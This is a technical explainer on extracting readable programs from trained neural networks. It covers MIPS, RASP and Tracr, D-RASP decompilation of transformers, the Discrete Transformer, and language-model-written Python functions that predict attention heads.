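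The results on real data were mixed. For one network that separates enzymes from other proteins, the winning entry disagreed with the network on 32.7% of sequences. Another team's entry and the organisers' clustering method had the same error rate to seven decimal places, so all three probably gave the same answer for every sequence. The winner came first because it was smaller and faster. On a second network trained on the same data, the best entry disagreed on fewer than 1% of sequences.

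Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig won the program extraction competition overall with the method in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. They finished first on nine of the ten networks in the second track. Their method combines automata learning with systematic testing for counterexamples. It uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it works on transformers as well as recurrent networks, but it doesn't identify anything inside them.

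### MIPS: from hidden states to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a fully automatic method that turns a recurrent network's hidden states into named variables and writes Python code that updates them.

#### Finding the smallest network

MIPS trains its own networks, rather than starting from an existing one, and looks for the smallest that does the task. Each candidate consists of a hidden state, a small network `f` that updates it, and a small network `g` that computes the output. Five numbers specify its size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of `f` and `g`. MIPS orders the roughly 75 million possible combinations by simplicity.

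For each combination it tries, the method trains five networks with different random starting weights. If none reaches 100% accuracy on test data, it moves on to larger networks. Once a network succeeds, a binary search looks for the smallest one that still works. Of the 62 tasks in the benchmark, 16 needed a hidden state of only one number, and the largest hidden state had 81 numbers.

#### Removing arbitrary choices from the weights

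Many different sets of weights compute the same function. A network that outputs the sum of the last two inputs could store the inputs separately:

```
a_t = x_t
b_t = a_(t-1)
y_t = a_t + b_t
```

But training could just as well produce this:

```
p_t = p_(t-1) - q_(t-1) + x_t
q_t = p_(t-1) - q_(t-1)
y_t = p_t
```

For the inputs 3, 5, 2, both versions output 3, 8, 7. The second network is the first in disguise, with `p = a + b` and `q = b`. In general, if the update is linear, any invertible matrix `A` gives another equivalent network:

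```
h' = A h      W' = A W A⁻¹      U' = A U      b' = A b      V' = V A⁻¹
```

A compiler's choice of registers is also arbitrary, but there are only a few registers to choose from, while there are infinitely many matrices `A`.

MIPS looks for the simplest version in five steps. It first rescales the hidden space so the states spread equally in every direction, which makes the next calculation more stable. Then it puts `W` into Jordan normal form, in which the entries of the hidden state affect each other as little as possible. In the example, this recovers the rule that one variable passes its value to another. The third step simplifies how the input enters the hidden state, and the fourth removes constants that have no effect on later states. The fifth rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. If the update isn't linear, MIPS ignores the nonlinear operators when it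 calculates `W`.

The five steps simplify the program that Michaud and colleagues extract from a network that adds the last five inputs. Without the steps, the program contains lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With them, it shifts the inputs through five variables and outputs their sum, `a+b+c+d+e`.

#### Reading bits from clusters

The next step is to find an abstraction map from hidden states to bits or whole numbers. One benchmark task is to add two binary numbers one pair of bits at a time, starting from the lowest. To add 3 and 1, the network reads the pairs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0), and should output 0, 0, 1, which is 4 with the lowest bit first. Its hidden state has to store whether there is a carry from one position to the next.

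About 10,000 hidden states of this network form four tight clusters, which can represent two bits, here the output bit and the carry bit. The correct matching of clusters to bit pairs isn't known in advance, so MIPS tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This search scales poorly, because three bits need 8 clusters and 40,320 assignments, and four bits need 16 clusters and about 21 trillion assignments.

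With the right assignment, the network becomes a lookup table. The new bits depend only on the sum of the old carry and the two input bits:

| Old carry + input bits | New output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Symbolic regression then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table. For bits, MIPS can always write a formula that lists every case in which the answer is 1. The carry has four such cases. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, as is true here, MIPS also tries a formula based on their sum, and it returns the shortest correct formula. The result is:

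```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

`a` is the output bit, `b` is the carry, `c` and `d` are the input bits, and `^` is exclusive or. MIPS inserts the formulas into a standard Python loop over the inputs. The result is the ripple-carry adder, a well-known design for adding binary numbers.

#### Reading whole numbers from a lattice

Some networks store whole numbers, and their hidden states lie on a regular grid, called a lattice. In a one-dimensional example from Michaud and colleagues, the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. Their greatest common divisor is 1.5, so every state has the form `1.5k + 0.2`, with `k` equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value `k = 3` didn't occur in the data.

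The abstraction map is `k = (h - 0.2) / 1.5`, but `k = (h - 1.7) / 1.5`, which gives `k` the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, fits equally well. The data determine the differences between the values of `k` but not which value of `h` corresponds to `k = 0`.

Noise can make the greatest common divisor far too small. If the third state were 6.22, the gaps would be 1.5, 3.02 and 1.48, and their exact greatest common divisor would be 0.02. MIPS therefore treats remainders below a threshold as zero. Dividing 3.02 by 1.5 leaves 0.02, so with a threshold of 0.05 the answer is still 1.5. MIPS tries many thresholds and picks the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data. For hidden states with several dimensions, it does the same with areas or volumes instead of gaps.

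If the function on whole numbers is linear, MIPS fits its coefficients and rounds them. Otherwise it tries every formula of up to six symbols until one fits 100 data points. The formulas are built from variables, constants and ten operations such as addition, absolute value and remainder.

### What MIPS could and couldn't do

In tests from early 2024, MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, and both failed on the same 19 tasks.

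This shows that the methods had different strengths at the time, but the comparison was uneven. For each task, GPT-4 Turbo saw one input list and one output list of ten numbers and had three attempts, while MIPS trained its networks on large numbers of examples. Language models have also improved a lot since, so the 13 tasks are weak evidence of what current models can't do. Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that no network learned perfectly, so the score of 32 measures only how well MIPS extracts programs from trained networks.

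MIPS solved addition in binary but not in bases 3 to 7, and running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed on running maximums and balanced parentheses. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes. Sometimes noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong numbers into the lookup table, as happened with the difference between two absolute values. A person can often still see the formula, but the search needs a perfect table. In other cases, the network uses continuous quantities, so its hidden states don't form a finite set. This is why MIPS failed to extract programs that find the most frequent number in a list.

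The failures on modular sums may have another cause. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks trained on modular addition use a few Fourier frequencies, and showed by intervening on the weights that high accuracy depends on those frequencies. Such a network represents numbers with sines and cosines, like positions on a clock face. MIPS only looks for bits and lattices, so it could miss this representation even if the network worked perfectly. Michaud and colleagues don't say what representation their networks used for these tasks.

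When extraction works, people can reason about the resulting program as they can about lifted code. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the extracted adder correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof, which they did by hand, is about the Python program. The evidence that the network also adds correctly is its perfect score on the test data.

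MIPS has only worked on small networks that it trained itself, and is still far from explaining large existing networks. Michaud and colleagues suggested transformers as a next step, and *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from the Discrete Transformer, a transformer designed for this purpose.

### Extraction in 2025 and 2026

Recent work also tends to adapt the network to the extraction method. Ginn and colleagues extract finite-state transducers, automata that write output as they read and can, for example, turn "run" and a set of grammatical tags into "runs". They train a plain recurrent network to predict each output symbol and penalise large weight matrices, which should make the network behave more like a finite state machine. They avoid LSTMs and similar networks because the extra memory in those networks makes the states harder to separate. Then they cluster the hidden states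 with k-means and, following Weiss and colleagues, split any cluster whose members differ in their next step.

Their data were real words rather than toy grammars. For word inflection, the extracted transducers matched those written by linguistics students in Cebuano (86.5% of test words correct) and Tajik (93.8%). In Ingrian, however, the extracted transducer scored 43.8% and the handwritten one 92.9%. Writing a transducer by hand took an expert about forty hours. The method did less well at predicting pronunciation and modernising old spellings, perhaps because the network reads only from left to right and these tasks often depend on later letters.

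Another restriction is that an ordinary DFA has a finite alphabet, while many networks take vectors of floating-point numbers as input. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) address this in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* with lattice automata, which can handle infinite alphabets. They learn the automata from recorded examples, without queries.

Symbolic regression is also used beyond recurrent networks. *SymTorch* (2026) offers several formulas for a network component, trading accuracy against simplicity, and the user chooses one to replace it. In one experiment, it recovered known force laws from a network trained on physical data. The method works well when the true relationship is a short formula, which is common in physics.

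Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use extraction to obtain guarantees. They consider planning problems in which an agent observes only part of its situation and must rely on memory. They first train a recurrent network to choose actions, then extract a finite-state controller that imitates it. Calculating exactly how well the network performs is generally intractable. But the controller and the environment model together form a Markov chain (a system that moves between states with known probabilities), and the program Storm can calculate its expected reward.

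Hudák and colleagues report that their method outperforms the best existing solvers on problems with many states. The guarantee applies to the controller, so the controller has to replace the network in use. The two then don't need to behave identically, as long as the controller performs well enough, and Hudák and colleagues found that it often does about as well as the network.

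## How are programs extracted from transformers?

An automaton suits a recurrent network because both read one symbol at a time and carry a state forward. A transformer has no such state and processes all positions in parallel, so a program that describes it has to specify what each position computes at each layer and which other positions it takes information from. RASP programs have this form, so most attempts to extract programs from transformers use RASP or one of its dialects.

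### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, which is short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. They are the same three researchers who used L* on recurrent networks. A variable in RASP is either a sequence, with one entry per input position, or a selector, a matrix with one entry per pair of positions. A program starts from `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It builds new variables with three operations:

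- An element-wise operation computes each entry from entries at the same position, as an MLP does. An example is `indices + 1`.
- `select` compares a query at each position with a key at every position and records in a selector which pairs satisfy a condition. The selector corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` gives each position the average of a sequence over the positions it selected, as an attention head does with its values.

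This program reverses its input:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select_all, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "hey", the first line averages 1, 0 and 0, which gives 1/3, so the length is 3. Position 0 then has the query 3 - 0 - 1 = 2, selects position 2 and copies "y". Position 1 copies "e" and position 2 copies "h".

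Averaging over the selected positions loses their number, which many programs need. A marker at the start of the input solves this. For example, a program can count the letter "a" in "§aba", where § is the marker, by having each "a" select both "a"s and the marker. It then averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/3, so three positions are selected, and two of them are "a"s.

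A RASP program also determines how large a transformer needs to be. Each `aggregate` becomes an attention head, which must be in a later layer than the heads whose results it uses, so reversal needs two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, rather than deriving the weights from the programs. The best transformer for each task exceeded 99.5% test accuracy on seven tasks and reached 96% on the eighth, ranking tokens by frequency. With one fewer layer, average accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9% to 23.1%.

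Transformers could still sort with one layer fewer than the RASP program predicted. The alphabet was small, so a single head could measure how often each token occurred, and the rest of the network could work out the sorted output from these frequencies. Even at the predicted size, the trained transformers' attention patterns clearly matched those of the RASP programs in only one of the eight tasks, and partly matched them in reversal. A RASP program thus shows one way a transformer can solve a task, but a trained network may solve it differently.

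A network's behaviour alone can't show which program it uses, so finding out requires looking at its weights. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 transformers from each program, and all 600 solved the task with at least 96% accuracy.

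### From programs to weights and back

*Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. RASP's sequences roughly correspond to the contents of the residual stream, its element-wise operations to MLPs, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` operations to an attention head.

A `select` that looks for equal tokens can be written as a matrix. Suppose each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else. If `W_Qᵀ W_K`, the product that compares queries with keys, is 100 times the identity matrix, then two equal tokens score 100 and two different tokens score 0. After softmax, the matching positions share almost all the attention equally, and each of the others gets about e^-100 times as much as a match. The result is a plain average over the selected positions, as in RASP.

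Because Tracr produces weights whose source program is known, Baker (2023), in a Cambridge master's thesis, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) and Langosco and colleagues (2024) all used transformers it had compiled to try to recover RASP programs from weights. These transformers are a useful but easy test, since the compiler arranges the weights to mirror the program and training need not do so.

There is, however, some reason to expect short programs in certain trained transformers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues studied length generalisation, the ability of a model trained on short inputs to handle longer ones. They conjectured that a transformer tends to have this ability if a short program in RASP-L solves the task. RASP-L is a dialect of RASP in which each position can by default select only itself and earlier positions, as in a language model.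 The conjecture may hold because the transformer has learned the program, since a program like the one for reversal works for any length.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by extracting programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. The method rewrites the whole network as a long program and then shortens it.

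### Rewriting a transformer as a program

The target language is D-RASP, the dialect for decompiling trained models. Its variables hold a vector at each position. Two are given at the start: `token`, which holds the token at each position as a one-hot vector, and `pos`, which does the same for the position number. There are four operations:

```
select:           α(i,j) = v_q(i)ᵀ A v_k(j)
aggregate:        v(i) = Σ_(j≤i) a(i,j) w(j),
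                  a(i,j) = softmax over j ≤ i of (α_1(i,j) + ... + α_p(i,j))
element_wise_op:  v(i) = f(v_1(i), ..., v_s(i))
project:          p(i) = A v(i)
```

Each program includes its own matrix `A` and function `f`, which can be anything. D-RASP's `select` returns a score instead of true or false as in RASP, and `aggregate` passes the scores through softmax, as transformer attention does. The last step adds the results of all `project` operations to get a score for each possible next token.

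The translation requires layer normalisation to be linear. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector and then divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. Without learned gains and shifts, it turns (2,0) and (4,0) into the same vector, (1,-1). It therefore can't be applied separately to the parts of a sum. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant, which they merge with the gain `g` into a new gain `g'`:

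```
LN(x) ≈ g' ⊙ (x - mean(x)) + s
```

A network satisfies the linear layer norm assumption if replacing its layer normalization with a linear version barely changes its outputs. Baroni and colleagues (2025) found that language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy this assumption with little loss in performance. The linear version multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so the translation into a program can merge the matrix into the weights that follow.

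The residual stream at the start of the first layer is then a sum of two parts, and the score that a head computes for positions `i` and `j` is a product of two such sums:

```
x_i = W_E token(i) + W_P pos(i)
score(i,j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j
```

`W_P` is the embedding matrix for positions. The translation merges the constant factor `1/√d` into the weights. Multiplying out gives four terms, and each becomes a selector:

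```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos,   op = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_P)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token, op = W_Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos,   op = W_Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_P)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
```

The matrix in `s1` has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entry for "b" and "c" is added to the attention score from a "b" to an earlier "c", whatever their positions. The matrix in `s4` does the same for pairs of positions, so a head that always attends to the previous position has large entries just beside the diagonal.

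These matrices also don't depend on the basis of the residual stream, whereas MIPS had to remove that dependence with its five simplification steps. A change of basis changes `W_E`, `W_Q` and `W_K`, but the changes cancel in the product, so two networks that differ only in this way have the same `s1`.

`a1` is a weighted histogram of the tokens that the head attends to, and `a2` is a weighted histogram of their positions. The head's original output is `W_O W_V W_E a1 + W_O W_V W_P a2`, so no information is lost. The MLP becomes an `element_wise_op` on all the variables so far, and each variable gets its own `project` at the end. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. Huang and colleagues prove that any GPT-2-style transformer whose layer normalisation is exactly linear computes exactly the same function as the program built from it this way.

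The program grows quickly with depth. In a model with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every existing variable, so the heads multiply the number of variables by five. If each MLP is also split into one function per variable, the number doubles. Two initial variables then become 20 after one layer, 200 after two, and 2,000 after three. Each head in the fourth layer needs a selector for every pair of these 2,000 variables, which makes 16 million selectors across the four heads.

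Huang and colleagues trained two such models, with one and four layers, to find the most frequent character in a string. The translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively.

### Shortening the program

The second step removes whatever has little effect on the output. Huang and colleagues do this by causal intervention, which means changing part of the network and observing the effect. To cut a connection between two components, they replace its signal with a fixed vector that carries no information about the input. The method learns this vector so that the replacement does as little damage as possible.

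Each connection also has a learned probability of being kept. Training adjusts all the probabilities together to keep the outputs close to the original model's and the number of connections small. A coefficient sets the trade-off between program size and accuracy, and varying it gives programs of different lengths.

To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, the method first prunes connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines. It then separates the surviving connections into individual paths and prunes those, and finally prunes the individual selectors.

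Match accuracy is the fraction of inputs for which the program and the network predict the same token at every position where the network was trained to produce output. Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if its match accuracy is at least 0.9, and they choose the shortest program that meets this threshold.

For the most frequent character, both translations shrink to three lines, which amount to:

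```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

With no selectors, every score is 0, so the head attends equally to all positions and `a1` contains each token's share of the string. In a string with two "a"s and one "b", "a" has twice the share of "b", so it gets the higher score.

The expression `inp==out` is a primitive, a named matrix from a small library that Huang and colleagues wrote. It is an identity matrix, while other primitives select the previous position, select a marker, or favour later positions. The method tries the primitives one at a time and keeps the first that preserves most of the match accuracy. It does the same for the functions of MLPs, using primitives such as "leave the vector unchanged" and "put a 1 at the largest entry and 0 elsewhere". If no primitive fits a matrix, the method pushes the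 matrix's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers to make it easier to read.

Primitives replaced 34% of the `select` matrices, 30% of the `project` matrices and 19% of the MLP functions in the published programs. The programs are short, but their code doesn't spell out what the remaining matrices and functions do. A reader has to work that out from a picture of each matrix or examples of each function's inputs and outputs.

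### Copying a string by hand

The program for copying a string without repeated tokens uses only primitives. Apart from some special treatment of markers, it is:

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1         = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2         = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits     = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
bias       = project(op=(out==end))
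prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

The model receives a start marker, a string and a separator, and has to write the string again, followed by an end marker. For the string "d b c", the variables are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | start | d | b | c | separator | d | b | c |
| `a1`: previous token | start | start | d | b | c | separator | d | b |
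| `a2`: retrieved token | | | | | start, d | b | c | separator |
| Prediction | | | | | d | b | c | end |

At position 5, the model has just written "d". The second selector selects the earlier position whose previous token was "d". This is position 2, where the token is "b", so the model writes "b" next. It then writes "c" after "b" in the same way.

The start and end of the copy need special treatment. No token has followed a separator yet, so the ordinary rule finds nothing at position 4. The simplest rule that works matches the separator with the start marker instead, which selects positions 0 and 1. Position 0 is included because it has nothing before it and can only attend to itself. After "c", the program retrieves the separator. If retrieved markers don't count towards the output, the small preference for the end marker in `bias` determines the next token, and the copy stops.

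The program doesn't depend on the length of the string, but it does require the tokens to be different. If the string were "d b d c", the program would find both "b" and "c" after "d" and couldn't choose between them. The mechanism is known as an induction head, and interpretability researchers had already found it in language models. According to Huang and colleagues, it is also the program that earlier work on length generalisation had proposed for this task.

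Another program recognises strings of balanced parentheses that nest at most four deep. At each position, it has to list the symbols that may come next. A single aggregation computes the shares of opening parentheses, closing parentheses and start markers so far. An element-wise function then allows another opening parenthesis only if the share of opening parentheses minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of start markers. After four opening parentheses, the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5, so the function does not allow another. Because the start marker occurs once, the network can compare counts although it only has averages. The counting program in RASP uses its marker for the same purpose.

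### Which models could be turned into programs

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with up to four layers and 256 dimensions on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. They tried many settings for each task and kept at least the model that generalised best. On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, counting and copying, at least one model generalised to the longest inputs, and the method found a program for each of these eight models. On the other three tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repetitions), no model generalised, and the method failed.

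They also trained models on 17 formal languages. Models for 14 languages generalised, and nine of these yielded programs. The three that didn't generalise yielded none.

To check how much depends on chance, they trained ten models with different random starting weights for each of the eight algorithmic tasks:

| Task | Models that generalised | Models that yielded a program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
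| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated token | 7 | 7 |
| Copying backwards, no repeated token | 8 | 9 |
| Copying, no repeated pair of tokens | 10 | 7 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |

Whether a model generalises is strongly but not perfectly linked to whether it yields a program. At least three models yielded a program without generalising, and at least three generalised without yielding one. A model counted as generalising if it was more than 90% accurate on the longest inputs, so some of these mismatches may be borderline cases.

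The programs were fairly stable across models. All ten models for the most-frequent-character task gave the same program, although their pruned networks had seven different structures. The seven models for the copying task gave three different programs.

### Two readings of the failures

The method failed on models that didn't generalise, which Huang and colleagues consider the correct result. They think such models have learned a collection of heuristics for which no short program exists. The training history of one copying model supports this. After 1,400 steps, it copied 99.9% of short strings correctly but only 81% of the longest ones, and the method failed. At the end of training, it copied 99.1% of the longest strings, and the method succeeded.

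A competing interpretation is that the method finds only programs that its language, D-RASP, can express. A network could implement a regular algorithm that uses the division in layer normalisation, and D-RASP would have no short program for it. The best evidence for this is that the method failed on five formal languages even though the models generalised, with 100% accuracy on the longest inputs. In each case, it failed because replacing layer normalisation with a linear version changed the model's behaviour too much.

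One of these languages is balanced parentheses nested at most three deep, even though the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A similar program would solve depth three, so either this model solved the task in some other way, or layer normalisation played a part that D-RASP can't describe. In either case, the failure to extract a program doesn't show that the model has no regular algorithm.

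Another of the five languages contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. To recognise them, a network has to remember the most recent 0 or 1. Earlier theoretical work had shown that C-RASP, a dialect based on counting, can't express this language. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted version of D-RASP, with rounded values and no access to positions, computes the same functions as C-RASP. They see the failure as consistent with the theory. They also suspect that their test strings were too easy to show whether the model had learned the language.

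They acknowledge that the method can miss a short program if layer normalisation isn't linear, or if an MLP can't be split into separate functions. They consider this uncommon, but five of 14 is a substantial share.

They also tested a simpler explanation for the failures on models that didn't generalise, which is that these models' outputs on long inputs may be too erratic for any short program to match. They took six models that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and looked for a program that matched each model on short inputs only. This worked for three of the models. For the other three, linear layer normalisation still reduced match accuracy to almost zero.

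These results suggest that many models that fail to generalise are messy inside, as Huang and colleagues believe, but they don't show that every failure has this cause. To separate the explanations, one could add normalisation to D-RASP as an operation and see whether short programs appear for the five languages.

The method has only worked on small models, each trained on one artificial task. It also assumes that a model has a learned vector for every position, as GPT-2 does, while most current language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program, though parts of it might be.

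### Transformers trained to be readable

Another approach is to change the transformer before training so that the trained network is easy to convert. Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced Transformer Programs in 2023. As *Weights to Code* describes them, each module learns which variables to read and adds its output to a list of separate variables, instead of adding it to a shared vector as in an ordinary residual stream. After training, all the choices are discrete, so every module can be translated directly into code.

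Training by small adjustments can't make discrete choices directly, because a choice between variable 1 and variable 2 has nothing in between. The usual solution is to start with a mixture and gradually sharpen it. If the scores of two variables are 2 and 1, softmax with a temperature `τ` gives the first variable this share:

```
share = e^(2/τ) / (e^(2/τ) + e^(1/τ))
```

At `τ = 10`, the share is about 0.52, so the module reads an almost even mixture. At `τ = 0.1`, it is 0.99995, and the module effectively reads only the first variable. The training method, Gumbel-softmax, also adds random noise to the scores so that the network tries different choices.

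According to *Weights to Code*, Gumbel-softmax often gets stuck in poor solutions and produces choices that aren't sharp enough. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son's Adaptive Transformer Programs (2025) address this by gradually switching to sparsemax, a function similar to softmax that can give an option a probability of exactly zero. In both systems, variables usually take values from a finite set.

*Weights to Code* introduces the Discrete Transformer, in which every variable is a single number at each position. An attention head chooses one earlier position and copies a number from it unchanged. Arithmetic takes place only in small MLPs, each of which normally reads two variables and writes one. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

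The extraction tests whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always copies the largest or smallest number in a window. For each small MLP, it searches for a short formula using symbolic regression, as MIPS does. Then it works backwards from the output and replaces each variable with its formula.

One task is to output 1 if the current bit `x` and the previous bit `p` differ, and 0 otherwise. The extracted program amounts to:

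```
v      = 3.57 (p - 0.41) (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 v + 0.17 x + 0.17 p
```

Multiplying this out gives approximately `0.99x + 0.99p - 2.00xp + 0.01`, which is very close to `x + p - 2xp`. This simplified formula gives exactly 0 for the bits 0 and 0, 1 for 0 and 1, and 0 for 1 and 1. Only the simplified formula shows what the network computes, because the original constants mean nothing individually.

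Designers control the architecture, so they can also influence which program the model learns. The Discrete Transformer normally finds the larger of two numbers with arithmetic in an MLP. Without MLPs, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number. In a simulation of a spring, it normally learned the rule `y_t = y_(t-1) - y_(t-2) + x_t`. When the researchers hid the last two outputs, it learned the equivalent rule `y_t = -y_(t-3) + x_t + x_(t-1)`.

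### What readability costs

*Weights to Code* compares the Discrete Transformer with MIPS on 24 tasks with whole-number data. MIPS solved 21 perfectly and the Discrete Transformer solved 20. Both failed on balanced parentheses, division by 3 and a task about magnetic fields, and the Discrete Transformer was 99% accurate on binary addition. MIPS can't handle fractional numbers, but the Discrete Transformer extracted accurate formulas for five other tasks that use them, such as moving averages and falling objects.

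The comparison somewhat favours the Discrete Transformer. Most of the tasks came from the MIPS benchmark, but the researchers left out those whose rules the symbolic regression tool couldn't express. Every sequence was ten numbers long, so the results provide little evidence about length generalisation. In tasks that require memory, such as a running sum, the network also received its own earlier outputs. It therefore only had to add the new number to its last output, whereas the networks in MIPS had to keep the sum in their hidden state.

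The researchers say they deliberately gave up expressive power for readability. A head that copies one number at a time can't compute an average over the whole input in a single step, so tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. For a task that required the mean of all numbers so far, the researchers had to bring back ordinary soft attention and add averaging to the operations the extraction recognises.

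The limit of two inputs per MLP has a similar effect. A small network with this limit failed to learn whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones, which depends on all three together, but it succeeded when allowed three inputs. Allowing four inputs made the formulas less accurate on some other tasks because the search had more possibilities to consider.

Larger networks can still be trained, but the programs extracted from them contain redundant code. A network with four layers, each with four heads and four small MLPs, produced a 78-line program for adding the last two numbers. A penalty on the output weights reduced it to 22 lines.

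It is harder to tell how much these restrictions reduce accuracy relative to an ordinary transformer, because the main comparison is with MIPS and the tasks are so simple that an ordinary transformer could probably solve most of them. The loss of generality is clearer. D-RASP decompilation starts from a transformer trained in the usual way, though it sometimes fails. The Discrete Transformer usually yields a program, but the program describes a network trained specifically for this purpose.

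## Can parts of a language model be replaced by code?

Extracting a whole program worked for small transformers that had each learned one artificial task. A language model learns many tasks at once, so a more modest aim is to replace one part at a time and leave the rest of the network alone. Attention heads are a natural place to start because their attention patterns are tables with a row and a column for every token in the text, which people can read without first finding any features.

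### A Python function for every head

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a Python function for every attention head in four pretrained models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Each function takes a sentence and predicts the head's attention matrix `A`.

Researchers first ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories, and recorded the attention matrices. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a prompt of about 4,000 tokens that listed the largest 2.5% of the attention weights as pairs of tokens. Claude then wrote a function to reproduce the head's attention matrices, which could use standard Python libraries for arithmetic and for parsing English. The researchers compared the function's output with the real matrices and showed Claude the sentences on which it had done best and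 worst. Claude revised the function once, and the researchers added whichever version did better on held-out sentences to their library of functions.

Their published prompt is about a head in GPT-2's first layer. In its first example sentence, each of the 11 tokens gives at least 96% of its attention to itself. A very short function would nearly reproduce this:

```
def predict_attention_map(sentence):
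    tokens = gpt2_tokenize(sentence)
    return tokens, np.eye(len(tokens))
```

`np.eye(n)` is an `n` by `n` matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The four models have 1,664 heads in total, and Hayes and colleagues ended up with one program for each head. This took fewer than 4,000 candidate programs and about $150 in fees, so cost is no obstacle to the method.

### How well the programs match

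To score a program, Hayes and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU). With `Â` for the program's prediction, it is:

```
IoU(A, Â) = Σ_ij min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ_ij max(A_ij, Â_ij)
```

Suppose a head mostly attends to the first token, and the program sends all attention there. For a text of three tokens, the calculation might be:

| Position | Head | Program | Sum of minima | Sum of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
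| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The IoU is 2.6/3.4, or about 0.76. Every row of both matrices sums to 1, so the IoU equals `m/(2 - m)`, where `m` is the share of attention that the program puts in the right place. An IoU of 70% therefore means about 82% of the attention is in the right place.

Hayes and colleagues scored each head twice, once with the program Claude had written for it and once with the best program in the whole library for that model:

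| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Head's own program, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 67% | 28% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | not given | not given |

All of these are mean IoUs. BERT, whose heads can also attend to later tokens, did worse than the other three.

The figures in the main text and the appendix differ by 7 or 8 points, and the abstract gives a third figure, a median as high as 70%. The difference between a mean and a median probably doesn't explain the gap. If no model has a median above 70%, half of Llama-3B's heads score 70% or less, and the other half would have to average at least 88% to bring the mean up to 79%. But the appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate. The figures may come from different versions of the program library, though Hayes and colleagues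 don't explain the difference. A typical score between 60% and 70% is the safer reading.

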